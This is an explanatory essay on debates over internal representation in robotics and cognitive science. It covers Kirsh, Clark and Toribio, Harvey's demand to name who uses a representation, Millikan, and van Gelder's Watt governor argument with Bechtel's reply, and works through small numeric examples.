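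Alfred was the only robot to complete this event, although it could not detect a coffeepot and someone had to tell it when one was nearby. One person wrote all the code for the contest in three days. Alfred planned by simple exhaustive search, which Gat called "trivial and uninteresting" by the standards of AI and counted in the design's favour. Gat wrote that researchers had long assumed planning was sufficient for intelligent behaviour, and that discovering it was insufficient did not make it unnecessary. The contest shows that a stored map is useful in a maze, at least when the organisers supply it, but not that every robot needs one.

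Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, objected that research on complete agents in real surroundings does not need robots, because a program that acts inside an operating system or a database has real surroundings too. Etzioni's "softbot" for the Unix operating system raised problems such as planning with incomplete information, which Etzioni thought Brooks's work on robots neglected in favour of sensing and movement.

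### Kirsh on tea and crutches

Kirsh accepted much of Brooks's argument. He called some activities that seem to need thought "situation-determined", meaning that the surroundings contain enough clues to settle what to do next. His example is a jigsaw puzzle, which is visually difficult but needs little reasoning. A piece either fits or does not, and a correct piece never spoils a later move, so the player does not have to look ahead. A player who is unsure can try a piece and see where it fails to fit.

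Making tea for guests takes planning, although pouring and stirring may need only the kind of control that Brooks's robots had. Someone has to work out how much water and how many cups the guests will need, and arrange the plates on the tray so that everything fits and stays upright on the way to the parlour. The right place for the first plate depends on plates that are still in the cupboard. Kirsh listed other activities that depend on more than the immediate surroundings, including dealing with people whose behaviour one has to predict, taking precautions, following a new recipe, and finding room in the refrigerator for a new pot.

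He thought that such activities need concepts. On his account, someone who has the concept of red can recognise what red things have in common and consider whether something else might be red. Concepts also let people use information that does not come from their own point of view. If you hear that a friend has broken his legs, you expect to see him on crutches and can recognise him at a distance even though he looks different. A robot that responds only to what it senses from where it stands has no obvious way to use such information.

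Kirsh also imagined a household robot that fetches a midnight snack. A robot built on Brooks's principles might open the refrigerator and let its strongest want decide among the contents. This works as long as the wants are few and one always prevails. People, however, weigh taste, diet and comfort against one another, and may prefer a voucher for a good lunch to the breakfast in front of them. Kirsh argued that the robot would need representations of absent things it wants to make such choices. He rejected the suggestion that this reasoning takes too long for everyday life, arguing that a person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second.

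These examples make a good case that concepts are useful, but Kirsh's reasons for thinking them necessary are weaker. He repeatedly wrote that it is "hard to see" how a system could manage otherwise, or that we know of no other way. He did consider that a designer could in principle give a robot a separate response to every situation it might meet. He objected that the number of responses would be enormous and that the designer would have to use concepts to work them out. This is a strong objection to designing such a robot, but a weaker one to the possibility that learning or evolution might produce it.

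### Representation-hungry problems

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave the objection its best-known form in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They accepted that Brooks's robots and similar models worked without internal representations, but argued that the surroundings supplied a suitable signal for all of these systems' tasks. They called other problems "representation-hungry", and a problem qualifies if it meets either of two conditions.

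Clark and Toribio's first condition is that the problem involves reasoning about things that are absent, non-existent or contrary to fact. Their example is macaques. Support from a high-ranking female often decides a fight, and she tends to support monkeys that have groomed her. Macaques often avoid fights with a monkey they have seen grooming such a female, even long after the grooming is over. When a macaque backs down, it cannot see the grooming, which is in the past, or the female's intervention, which may never happen. Clark and Toribio thought that a good explanation would, at first sight, need a stored record of who groomed whom and some representation of rank.

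The second condition is that the problem requires a response to things that share only an abstract property and have little in common physically. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, a paper from 2025 or later that rejects Clark and Toribio's argument, illustrates this with the pope's belongings. A ring, a robe and a mitre look nothing like each other, and the light they reflect doesn't reveal their owner. Suppose a museum guard has to keep visitors away from all of them. On Clark and Toribio's account, the guard's brain must first bring these different sights under one inner state, and the guard's further behaviour then depends on that state. They took the content of the state to be the property the objects share, in this case belonging to the pope.

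Clark and Toribio, following the philosopher John Haugeland, defined a representation as an inner stand-in for something that is not reliably present. They argued that robot insects were the wrong evidence for a general claim about cognition, because the robots had not solved the problems on which a representationalist should rely. They did not claim that a representation-free explanation of those problems was "simply inconceivable". They also credited the sceptics with showing that representation comes in many kinds and degrees.

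### Judging a reach without trying it

An obvious reply is to model a representation-hungry task without representations. Clark had named thinking about the outcome of imagined actions as one such task, and this prompted an experiment by van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager (2000), in *The Dynamics of Simple Prediction*. Each participant stood facing a plastic cylinder on a small table, which was 75 cm beyond the furthest point the person could reach by leaning forward. The experimenter handed over wooden rods between 57 and 91.5 cm long, one at a time, and the participant said whether each was long enough to reach the cylinder, without trying it. In some runs the rods became longer by 1.5 cm at a time, too little to notice from one rod to the next, and in others they became shorter or came in random order.

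The natural explanation is that people build an inner model of the table, the rod and their own arm, imagine the reach and note the result. Van Rooij and her colleagues instead used a model that other researchers had developed for the way people classify speech sounds. It describes the person's judgement as a ball on a curved surface whose height is

V(x) = kx − ½x² + ¼x⁴.

Here x is the judgement, and k is a number that tilts the surface. When k is 0, the surface has two equally deep valleys, at x = 1, meaning "no", and x = −1, meaning "yes". The ball can rest wherever the surface is level and curves upwards on both sides. The slope is k − x + x³, so both valleys exist only while k is between about −0.385 and 0.385. Below that range only the "no" valley exists, and above it only the "yes" valley. As k rises, a ball in the "no" valley stays there until the valley disappears, then rolls to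 "yes".

By itself, this model predicts that people stick to an answer for too long, so that they change to "yes" at a longer rod on the way up than the one at which they change back to "no" on the way down. But k also depends on the person's earlier answers:

k = λ + (N_no − N_yes)S.

The quantity λ (lambda) grows with the rod's length, N_no and N_yes grow as the person repeats each answer, and S reflects characteristics of the person that the experimenters could not measure. A long series of "no" answers raises k, so the first "yes" comes sooner, and a long series of "yes" answers lowers k, so "no" returns while the rods are still fairly long. If S is large enough, people will change their answers too early in both directions.

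People changed their answers early in about seven out of ten paired runs and late in about one out of five. On average, they switched to "yes" at about 67 cm when the rods were getting longer and to "no" at about 71 cm when the rods were getting shorter. The true limit was about 75 cm, so the participants overestimated their reach and gave more "yes" answers than "no" answers. From this, the model correctly predicted that early changes would be more frequent in runs that went up and then down than in runs that went down and then up.

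The researchers concluded that such predictions are better understood through the changing shape of the surface than through stable representational structures. The experiment supports the model as a description of how earlier answers influence later ones, but it does not show that the model is better than a representational one, because the researchers did not test the two against each other. The model also takes the length of the rod as given. It does not explain how people perceive that length or relate it to the distance of the table and the reach of their arm, which are the steps where a representationalist would expect representations. The task also did not call for much representation of absent things, since the rod was in the person's hand, the table was in view, and only the reach itself was absent.

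### Does absence make the difference?

In *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), Degenaar and Myin replied to the argument itself by asking whether a thing's absence is any reason to explain behaviour by representations if its presence is not. Suppose a woman walks around a sideboard in her hallway every day. After someone removes it, she still walks the same curve in the dark. If she did not need a representation of the sideboard while it was there, it would be odd to say that she acquired one when it was removed, since the same processes may be guiding her steps in both cases.

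They applied this reasoning to visual imagery. On one theory, imagining a red patch means going through part of the activity of seeing one. Some evidence supports this. People who imagine an object tend to move their eyes as they would when looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt the image. If seeing needs no inner picture, imagining may not need one either. If seeing does need one, so does imagining, but the object's absence is not the reason.

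They reply to the abstract cases that many causes can have the same effect without the effect representing them. You can move a small piece of iron with your hand, your breath or a magnet, and the iron's movement does not represent any of these. So even if the pope's ring and robe produce the same state in the guard's brain, that is not enough to make the state a representation.

Degenaar and Myin are right that absence alone does not show that behaviour depends on representations, but the sideboard is an easy example. The woman merely repeats a habit that no longer fits the hallway. A macaque that saw a rival grooming this morning changes its behaviour towards that rival this afternoon, perhaps for the first time. Kirsh's tea maker adjusts the number of cups to suit guests who have not yet arrived. In both of these cases the behaviour fits the absent thing and changes when the facts about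 it change. The iron also differs from the guard's brain state, because nothing goes on to use the iron's movement. A representationalist would do better to argue from the wider role that a state plays than from absence alone. Degenaar and Myin acknowledge that someone might argue this way, and they leave the argument open.

### Information in the surroundings

Facchin attacks a different step. He says Clark and Toribio's argument works only if the surroundings generally fail to supply information about absent and abstract things, and he thinks they usually do supply it. A woman who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan can get to the cathedral, some 60 km away, without an inner map of the city, because she can use signs, metro maps and a phone, and ask people for directions. Similarly, several species of wasp leave a chemical mark where they have already searched, so they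 don't have to remember the place. Even the macaques may have more information available than Clark and Toribio supposed, since monkeys that groom each other often keep close together, and a high rank is often visible in an animal's behaviour.

For the abstract condition, Facchin uses an artificial neural network, a program made of simple units with adjustable connections. In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained such networks to tell rocks from metal mines by their sonar echoes, though no single feature of the echoes distinguishes the two. A network with no middle layer between input and output did this fairly well, and Facchin argues that it had no place for an internal representation. But networks with a middle layer did better on new echoes, and a representationalist could also say that the output itself groups many different echoes under one state, as Clark and Toribio require.

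The traveller in Milan has to follow the signs to the metro rather than those to the toilets or the car park. The same signs surround everyone at the airport, and what sets her apart is her destination, the cathedral, which she has never seen. Facchin replies that this concerns her inner mechanisms, whereas he aims only to show that the information is available, not that she has no representations. But Clark and Toribio asked for an explanation of behaviour, and the signs provide only part of that explanation.

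His second argument accepts their assumptions. Representationalists usually say that even ordinary seeing has to deal with ambiguous signals, since a small ball nearby and a large ball further away can cast the same image on the retina. If so, seeing is already representation-hungry, and robots such as Brooks's have solved a representation-hungry problem without representations. The argument works against someone who grants, as Clark and Toribio did, that the robots had none, but anyone who counts the messages inside Allen as representations can reject it.

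Nobody in this exchange has shown that representation-hungry problems cannot be solved without representations. Clark and Toribio did not claim it, and Kirsh mostly argued from the lack of a known alternative. But it does seem that if an animal's behaviour now depends on a past event, some effect of that event must have lasted until now, in the animal or around it. Facchin mentions robots without any memory that learn to take the correct turn in a maze because their position relative to the walls preserves the information they need, as a stored number would. The wasp's chemical mark is also a lasting effect, but so are tree rings, and whether such an effect counts as a representation again seems to depend on whether it has a user.

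## Harvey's demand to say who uses a representation

Inman Harvey used artificial evolution to produce control systems for robots at the University of Sussex. In *Untimed and Misrepresented* (1992), he gave the formula "P is used by Q to represent R to S" and asked anyone who speaks of a representation to first say who Q and S are.

In the formula, P is the vehicle, Q is whoever uses it to refer to something, R is what it stands for, and S is whoever Q is addressing. In Grice's bus example, P is the three rings of the bell, Q is the conductor, R is the fact that the bus is full, and S is the driver.

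Harvey's main target was the habit of treating the brain as a computer. He thought it had narrowed research on artificial neural networks by leading researchers to neglect the timing of signals and to talk of representations without saying who uses them. He did not argue against the computer view itself, but referred readers to Dreyfus, Gibson, Maturana and Varela, among others, for such arguments. Someone who believes in internal representations can reject all of these writers' arguments and still accept Harvey's demand.

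### Why a symbol needs a community

Harvey thought that philosophers and computer scientists tend to speak as if a symbol stood for an object by itself. Mathematicians can safely talk this way because they are all trained to use the same symbols for the same things, and the agreement works so well that they easily forget it. But "nothing can be referred to without somebody to do the referring", Harvey wrote, and Q, who uses the symbol, and S, to whom it represents the object, normally belong to a community that has settled on a usage.

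Harvey's examples are signs that vary from one community to another. Many Europeans and Americans beckon by repeatedly bending the tip of a raised forefinger, while people in Turkey hold a hand out flat, palm down, and flap it. In Mao's China, he wrote, a red traffic light meant go. He may have overstated this, since the Red Guards' demand for the change is better known than any general adoption of it. He left the sentence out when he reused the passage in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational* (2005). His argument requires only that a sign could vary in this way. If a red light can mean "stop" to one group of drivers and "go" to another, nobody can say what it represents without saying to whom. Harvey challenged those who think Q and S unnecessary to explain how the same sign can then stand for different things. He also thought that anyone who speaks of a representation should at least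 be able to suggest how the convention behind it arose.

He then turned to computers. A programmer who writes a program about a growing population may call one of its variables pop_size. The variable represents the size of the population to her and to anyone else who uses the program. The computer would produce the same results if she had called it x7.

Other variables concern only the inside of the program. One called i, for instance, may count how many times the program has repeated a step. Harvey suggested that programmers think of such a program as a team of homunculi, or little people, one of whom keeps count while others keep track of other variables. Within this team, i represents the count. The homunculi are a metaphor, but the programmer can treat them as Q and S.

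### What the middle of a neural network represents

An artificial neural network usually has input units, output units, and "hidden" units between them. The researcher decides what the activity of the input and output units stands for, just as the programmer decides what pop_size stands for, but nobody decides this for the hidden units, whose connections come from training. Researchers still ask what the hidden units represent. Harvey thought many of them were asking what the activity represents "in some absolute sense to God", and compared their eagerness to that of people who read the future in the innards of a sacrificed chicken.

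Harvey proposed a "more principled way" to speak of internal representations. An observer divides the network into two or more parts and treats them as communicating. Q and S are then parts of the network, and P is the activity that passes between them. A program's listing shows how its author divided the work, but a trained network has only units, connections, connection strengths and update rules, so an observer can usually divide it in many ways. Harvey saw little reason to prefer one division over another, and held that "who is representing what to whom" depends on where the observer draws the boundaries.

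Harvey considered the usual claim that a network contains internal representations a "rather too terse shorthand" for proposing a way to divide the network. He applied this idea to a well-known 1986 chapter in which Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described distributed representations, which are carried by the activity of many units together. He thought the chapter made sense if the reader took successive layers to be Q and S, although they had not said so. But he found it difficult to work out "what, if anything, is being said" in more philosophical writing about neural networks.

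Harvey acknowledged the danger of claiming to be the only person in the platoon who is in step, but said he would remain puzzled until someone clearly laid out an alternative. In 2005 he still knew of no well-defined alternative. Definitions that don't mention a user are easy to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, describes representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for or are about other entities. This definition specifies where representations are and what they do, but a follower of Harvey would still want to know who or what uses them.

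### One network divided in two ways

A small invented network shows how the answer can change. Suppose a wheeled robot has a light sensor on each side. The left sensor sends its reading to a unit called A, which drives the right wheel. The right sensor sends its reading to a unit called B, which drives the left wheel. A and B also hold each other back, because each subtracts half of the other's activity from the reading it receives:

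A = left reading − ½B

B = right reading − ½A

If the left sensor reads 8 and the right sensor reads 7, A settles at 6 and B at 4, since 8 − 2 = 6 and 7 − 3 = 4. The right wheel turns at speed 6 and the left at speed 4, so the robot swings left, towards the light. Without the links between A and B, the wheel speeds would be 8 and 7, and the robot would turn less sharply.

One observer draws a boundary that separates the wheels from the sensors and from A and B. Another divides the network lengthwise into two chains. The left-hand chain runs from the left sensor through A to the right wheel, and the right-hand chain runs from the right sensor through B to the left wheel.

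| Division | Q | P | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the wheels | the sensors, A and B | the pair A = 6, B = 4 | the light is to the left | the two wheels |
| Lengthwise, one direction | the left-hand chain | A = 6 | how bright it is on the left | the right-hand chain |
| Lengthwise, other direction | the right-hand chain | B = 4 | how bright it is on the right | the left-hand chain |

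The robot and the numbers are the same in every row. In the first division, A's activity is half of a message to the wheels about the direction of the light. In the lengthwise division, it is a whole message about brightness on one side, and the other chain uses it. A's signal to the right wheel is no longer a message, because A and the wheel now belong to the same part. An observer who treats the whole network as one part will find no messages in it, and so no internal representations in Harvey's sense. Even with the division fixed, R is open to dispute, since one could also read the pair of numbers as a command to turn left.

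Harvey considered finding the natural division by looking for parts with many connections inside them and few between them. This test does not help here, because each of the two divisions cuts two of the network's six links. Harvey also pointed out that the most common division of networks, into layers, usually fails the test. In a typical layered network, the units in a layer connect only to the next layer and not to one another.

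### Are representations needed?

An observer can divide any network into parts somehow, and so can always describe what passes between them as representation. Harvey concluded that being able to do this proves very little, and that "whether it is useful to do so is another matter". He asked whether representations are needed and answered no, meaning that we have no reason, before investigating, to assume that every part of the brain is modular enough for talk of representation to be relevant. He allowed that such talk might be useful in some circumstances and called this "an experimental matter". He added that he was not claiming that no part of the brain could be usefully interpreted as doing parallel computation, or that engineers should never build intelligent machines that do.

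Harvey borrowed a distinction from David Marr to explain how a system might not divide usefully into parts, although Marr's theory of vision is a standard example of the approach Harvey rejected. In 1977 Marr had divided AI theories into two types. A Type 1 theory breaks a problem into smaller ones and gives a procedure for solving them. A Type 2 theory applies when a problem can be solved only by many processes acting at once, and the simplest description of their interaction is the interaction itself. Harvey inferred that an observer could divide a Type 2 system only arbitrarily, so "representation" would probably be of little use in describing it. He agreed that Type 1 theories are preferable where they exist, but added that we cannot know in advance whether they do.

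Harvey suggested that parts of the brain might be as complicated as the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with a computer that spent thousands of hours checking a large number of special cases, and nobody can take in the proof as a whole. The comparison supports Harvey only in part. The proof has no short explanation, but it divides easily into cases that the computer can check one by one, whereas a Type 2 system has neither a short explanation nor convenient parts.

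Two other observations bear more directly on brains. Signals from the eye reach the visual cortex through a relay station, the lateral geniculate nucleus, which receives many more fibres from the cortex than from the eye. Harvey thought that people who treat the brain as a computer tend to expect one-way traffic between its parts, and asked how they would make sense of this feedback. He also wanted networks in which each connection had its own delay. In the networks that researchers usually studied, either every signal took exactly one tick of a common clock or a single unit, chosen at random, changed at a time. If many processes overlap without a common clock, an observer finds it much harder to divide them into successive stages.

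*Friends Reunited?*, a later paper on evolved robots, treats a similar difficulty as a threat to explanation by inner representations and calls it continuous reciprocal causation. It arises when the parts that together produce some behaviour constantly affect one another's contributions. Units A and B are a small example, since A is at 6 only because B is at 4, and B is at 4 only because A is at 6. With two units we can solve the equations and still describe what each sends to the other, but with thousands this may be hopeless. Feedback does not by itself rule out communication, though, since two people on the telephone constantly affect each other and still tell each other things. As Harvey's remark about experiment implies, we have to study a particular network to find out whether it is a Type 2 system.

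In *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines*, his Sussex colleagues Cliff and Noble explained why brains might differ from engineered machines in this respect. Engineers, they observed, usually split a problem into smaller ones and build a module for each. The modules need intermediate representations to pass on their results, so this method guarantees that the machine will contain representations. Evolution doesn't work this way, so which kinds of representation an evolved controller uses, if any, is an empirical question. Cliff and Noble added that researchers lacked a definition of representation precise enough to answer this question at the level of causes and mechanisms.

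### Metaphorical little people

In 2005 Harvey also proposed a reason why scientists talk about representations so readily. People explain unfamiliar things in terms of familiar ones, and he suggested that language developed partly, and perhaps mainly, to help people understand, plan and manipulate their relationships with each other. People therefore tend to describe machines as if there were people working inside them. In his example, the thermostat of a central heating system is like a little person who checks the temperature and sends a message to a little manager, who orders a switch to turn on the boiler. Harvey had no objection to this as an everyday explanation.

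Harvey objected to using the same language to explain how a physical mechanism can have a mind at all, because the explanation then assumes a homunculus. He compared this to Beatrix Potter's story in which lettuce makes rabbits sleepy because it is "soporific", which only means that it makes them sleepy. He recommended using words such as "goal" and "desire" to describe what an animal or robot does, and only physical terms to describe its mechanism.

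Robot builders break this rule when they label a signal by what they hope it indicates. Harvey's example is an infrared detector that helps a robot avoid walls. Its output voltage depends on the distance to the nearest object, but also on the surrounding light and the material of the object's surface, so it would be a mistake to label the voltage "distance-to-wall".

Harvey's argument is strong against anyone who offers internal representations as a complete explanation of the mind without explaining how they work. It is weaker against a neuroscientist who says that one group of cells represents the position of the hand to another. The neuroscientist may only want to describe how the cells cooperate, and can replace the phrase with a longer, purely physical description. Harvey himself treats this way of speaking as normal and useful in his account of the central heating.

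In 2008 Harvey published a conference paper called *Misrepresentations*. He argued in its abstract that the parties to these controversies waste much time because they use "representation", and especially "internal representation", in various, often incompatible senses. He also said he had a hypothesis about why people are so reluctant to recognise this. He expected "linguistic hygiene" to clear away the fruitless disputes and leave interesting real problems, well suited to the methods of artificial life, the field that studies living things by building artificial ones. In December 2011 he gave a guest talk entitled "Metaphorical homunculi: we don't really have little men inside our heads" in the ShanghAI Lectures, a videoconference series on embodied intelligence. Labhart (2014), in *ShanghAI Lectures*, introduced the recording as a talk about representation and its issues.

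Other writers have also looked to language for the source of the trouble. Zahnoun (2018), in *Explaining the reified notion of representation from a linguistic perspective*, asked why the idea of thing-like inner representations has proved so resilient in mainstream cognitive science, and doubted that scientific practice is its main support. The philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery are less worried by the variety of uses. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), they discussed their suggestion that it may be acceptable for researchers to use the word in slightly different ways, and that this may even help disciplines to communicate. Harvey, however, complained of incompatible uses. Two laboratories can cooperate if one means a little more by "representation" than the other, but not if one is describing the cells and the other a way of dividing them up.

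### Does all representation involve communication?

Harvey's formula describes one person telling something to another. It also covers a person who talks to herself, as he noted, or who writes a shopping list, since she can be both Q and S. But he also said that symbols and representation "stand firmly in the linguistic domain" and that, to an outside observer, they are therefore arbitrary. This is true of words, gestures and traffic lights, but much less true of maps. Drivers could agree that red means go, but no agreement would make a map of Leeds useful for getting around Milan. A map uses conventions, such as the colour for motorways, but its lines must also be arranged as the roads are.

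Some philosophers think that internal representations are more like maps than words. Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation, roughly, as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence between a set of vehicles and a target domain to accomplish some task. Artiga doubts that the notion can do what recent theories require of it, but the definition does describe a kind of representation without mentioning a sender or an audience. It still requires something in the system to use the correspondence, so it is fair to ask what does.

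We can stretch Harvey's formula to cover the map in Mataric's robot Toto. When Toto passes a wall, one part of its program stores a landmark, and other parts may steer by it much later. We could call the first part Q and the others S, but "Q" would then mean only whatever produced the vehicle, and nothing is addressing anyone. The user seems to matter more than the sender, since tree rings have a producer in the tree's growth and lack only a user.

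Harvey's question about where the convention comes from also has an answer for neural networks, even without any agreement between the parts. Training adjusts the connections into and out of a unit at the same time, according to how well the whole network performs, so a given pattern of activity comes to affect later units in a way that suits what caused it. A second network trained from a different random start may use a different pattern for the same purpose, somewhat as Europeans and Turks beckon differently. Harvey's comparison with conventions therefore fits trained networks better than it fits maps.

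### Producers and consumers inside one animal

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan had already worked out in the 1980s how one part of an animal, the producer, could represent something to another part, the consumer, without an observer to interpret either of them. One of her examples involves separate animals. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. On Millikan's account, the splash is about danger because diving benefits the beavers only if there is danger. If there is none, the splash misrepresents their situation, and the others interrupt what they were doing for nothing.

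Natural selection has shaped beavers' slapping and diving to work together, and neither the beaver that slaps nor those that dive have to understand what a signal is. Selection can shape two mechanisms inside one animal in the same way, so that one produces a state and the other responds to it. The state is about whatever has to be true for the response to succeed in the way that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce. The two mechanisms are the Q and S that Harvey asks for, and neither is a little person. The account also avoids his complaint about smuggled words, because Millikan explains "consumer" in terms of natural selection, without using mental vocabulary. William Bechtel, another American philosopher, later included a consumer in his own definition of representation.

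Harvey had no objection in principle to parts of one system filling the two roles, and wrote in 1992 that Q and S may often be layers or modules within a network. He and Millikan differ over what makes something a separate part. Harvey holds that an observer draws the boundary, while Millikan holds that evolution has already set it, so a scientist can be right or wrong about where it lies.

History may not always produce a single boundary, however. Suppose the light-seeking network had evolved because robots that reached the light had the most offspring. The links to the wheels and the links between A and B would both have helped them reach it. Millikan could reasonably reply that A's activity has two consumers, the right wheel and unit B, and represents something slightly different to each. But then, even on her account, the question "What does A represent?" may have no single answer until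 someone specifies the consumer.

### Relative but not arbitrary

On his web page, Harvey described his philosophical approach to AI as "taking relativism seriously" and listed "unthinking closet Platonists" among his pet hates. But a claim can be relative without being arbitrary, so his demand to say who uses a representation need not make representation a matter of opinion. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both speeds are facts, but each depends on what it is measured against.

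Harvey's account works in a similar way. Once an observer has divided the network lengthwise, what passes between the two chains and what difference it makes are matters of fact. If an experimenter cuts the link from A to B but leaves the link from B to A, A's message no longer holds down B, the chain on the dimmer side. B rises to 7 and A falls to 4.5, so the left wheel turns faster than the right and the robot swings away from the light. The observer chose the division, but the result of the experiment did not depend on that choice.

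There are 31 ways to split the six units into two groups, and some are worse than others. One puts the left sensor, B and the right wheel in one group, and the right sensor, A and the left wheel in the other. All six links then cross the boundary, so the units within each group have no direct effect on one another. This division doesn't help anyone understand the robot. Harvey's remark that one division is usually about as good as another is therefore too strong for this network, although it does hold for the two divisions in the table.

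*Representation Re-construed* also makes representation depend on how someone regards a system, but the choice is whether to construe the system as an organism. In this view, cognitive scientists attribute representations only to systems they construe that way. This would explain why they do not say that a gun's firing pin represents whether someone has pulled the trigger, although the pin's movement depends reliably on the trigger.

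This relativity matters little to a neuroscientist who wants to know how one group of cells influences another, and who can simply add "if we divide the brain like this". It is a serious problem for philosophers who hope to explain how anything comes to have meaning. An observer who divides up a brain must already be able to represent it, so this ability cannot come from representations that exist only relative to an observer's division. Millikan tries to avoid this circle by appealing to evolutionary history. Harvey took it as a reason to build robots from components that he did not intend to carry representations.

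## The Watt governor and the rival definitions applied to it

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued against representation using the governor that James Watt built in the late eighteenth century to keep steam engines at a steady speed. In *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995), he compared the governor with an imaginary computer that would do the same job. The computer would need representations, but van Gelder argued that the governor has none. He wanted to show that a task that seems to require computation may not, and that minds might be more like the governor than like a computer, though he did not think the governor has a mind.

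### Two ways to govern a steam engine

A steam engine turns a heavy flywheel, which drives other machines, such as looms. Weaving needs a steady speed, but the flywheel speeds up when someone disconnects a loom and slows down when the fire burns low. A person or a device therefore has to keep adjusting the throttle valve, which controls how much steam reaches the engine.

Van Gelder's computational device would work in steps:

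1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two are the same, go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate the adjustment to the valve that will change it by that amount.
5. Adjust the valve and go back to step 1.

The device has to keep the result of each measurement for the next calculation, so it needs something like a number that stands for the speed and another that stands for the pressure. It also computes, repeats a sequence of separate steps, and consists of parts that each do one job and pass on the result, like a team of homunculi. Van Gelder held that a device with any one of these four features, including representation, will normally have the others.

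Watt adapted his governor from a mechanism that millers already used in windmills. The flywheel turns an upright spindle, and two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage joins the arms to the steam valve, so that rising arms close it and falling arms open it. The engine receives less steam when it runs too fast and more when it runs too slowly. The mechanic sets the desired speed by adjusting the linkage, and no part of the governor stores that speed or compares anything with it.

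### How the arms move

Van Gelder described the movement of the arms with an equation that goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's analysis of governors:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

Here θ (theta) is the angle between an arm and the spindle, which is 0 when the arm hangs straight down. Its rate of change is dθ/dt, and its acceleration is d²θ/dt². The speed of the engine is ω (omega), and n is a constant for the gearing, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The other constants are the acceleration due to gravity g, the length of the arm l, and the friction at the hinges r.

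The first term on the right is the effect of the rotation, which swings the balls outwards. The second is gravity, which pulls them back down, and the third is friction, which slows any movement. The cosine appears in the first term because the rotation pushes each ball horizontally, and only the part of the push at right angles to the arm can swing the arm.

If the spindle turns at a constant speed, the arms eventually settle at one angle. Their velocity and acceleration are then both zero, so the friction term disappears and the other two terms must cancel out:

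(nω)² cos θ sin θ = (g/l) sin θ.

This holds if the arm hangs straight down, because sin θ is then 0. In any other position we can divide both sides by sin θ, which gives

cos θ = g / (l(nω)²).

If the arms are 0.5 metres long and g is 9.81 metres per second squared, g/l is 19.62. At a spindle speed of 5 radians per second, about 48 turns a minute, cos θ is 19.62/25, or 0.785, and the arms settle at about 38 degrees. At 6 radians per second they settle at about 57 degrees, and at 7 at about 66 degrees. The angle is therefore not proportional to the speed, since the step from 5 to 6 raises the arms by 19 degrees and the step from 6 to 7 by only 9. Below about 4.4 radians per second the formula has no solution, because a cosine can't be greater than 1, and the arms hang down, so their angle is the same at 2 radians per second as at 4.

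All this assumes that the engine's speed stays fixed. Once the linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, the arm angle also affects the speed. Van Gelder gave the second equation, for the engine's speed, only in outline. In it, the speed's rate of change depends on the current speed, the throttle setting (which depends on the arm angle), and other factors such as the load.

### Four reasons against representation

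Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else, under some general scheme, and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards that thing. He gave four reasons against saying that the arm angle represents the engine's speed in this way, though he admitted that the description is tempting.

Van Gelder observed that the usual explanation of the governor never mentions representations, so describing it in these terms seems useless. He also argued that a correlation between the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine would not be enough to make one represent the other.

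In fact, he continued, the correlation is poor. Suppose the spindle has been turning steadily at 5 radians per second, with the arms at 38 degrees. Someone disconnects a loom, and the spindle speeds up almost at once to 6 radians per second. At that speed the arms would settle at 57 degrees, but at first they are still at 38 and, by the equation, accelerating upwards at about 5.4 radians per second squared. As they rise they close the valve and the engine slows down, so by the time they reach 57 degrees the speed is no longer 6. The same angle can also occur at different speeds. The arms may pass 50 degrees on the way up with the spindle turning at 6 radians per second, and again on the way down with it turning at 5. The angle and the speed have to match only at equilibrium, when neither is changing.

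Van Gelder considered his remaining reason the deepest. The arm angle and the engine's speed continuously determine each other's behaviour, and he thought the relation of one thing standing for another was too simple to describe this. He called representation "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool" and thought the right one was the mathematics of dynamical systems.

### Bechtel finds a user in the governor

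In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), William Bechtel replied that the arm angle does represent the engine's speed. His definition requires a thing represented, a representation, and a user that relies on the representation to act or think about the thing. In the governor, these are the speed of the flywheel, the angle of the arms, and the valve.

Bechtel emphasized the user of a representation most. He took from Millikan the idea that something can represent even if it is never right. If there were never a leak, an instrument designed to detect radiation leaks might give only false alarms, but they would still be about leaks. He also thought the user helps determine what a state represents. In a 1959 study, Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that fire faster when a small, blob-like shape moves across their part of the visual field. This finding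 alone does not show whether the cells detect bugs or small moving blobs. Bechtel thought they detect bugs, because the frog responds to the firing in a way suited to catching them.

Bechtel answered van Gelder's first argument by saying that an explanation of the governor can involve representation without using the word. It does so if it includes a state that stands in for another and a part that uses the first state because it stands in for the second. The governor has three parts that work on different principles. Steam pressure and the resistance of the load set the speed of the flywheel, centrifugal force sets the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage sets the opening of the valve. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to put information about the speed into a form that the valve could use. Bechtel thought that people leave this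 unsaid because the device is so simple that they see it at once.

He agreed with van Gelder that correlation is not enough for representation, which is why his definition includes a user. He did not consider the lag an objection, since it only means that the arms sometimes misrepresent the speed. An angle of 38 degrees at a speed of 6 radians per second might even seem to help his case, since it suggests that the arms can misrepresent the speed.

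However, it is not clear what, if anything, the arms misrepresent. At that moment the angle could misrepresent the present speed as 5 radians per second, or it could correctly represent the speed a moment earlier. It could also be a command to the valve to open by a certain amount, rather than a representation of speed. Bechtel would point to the valve to decide between these readings, but the valve moves the same way under all three. We can appeal to Watt's intention to control the speed, just as a thermostat's designer settles what its metal strip is for. But brains have no designer, and appealing to evolution instead may not settle such fine distinctions.

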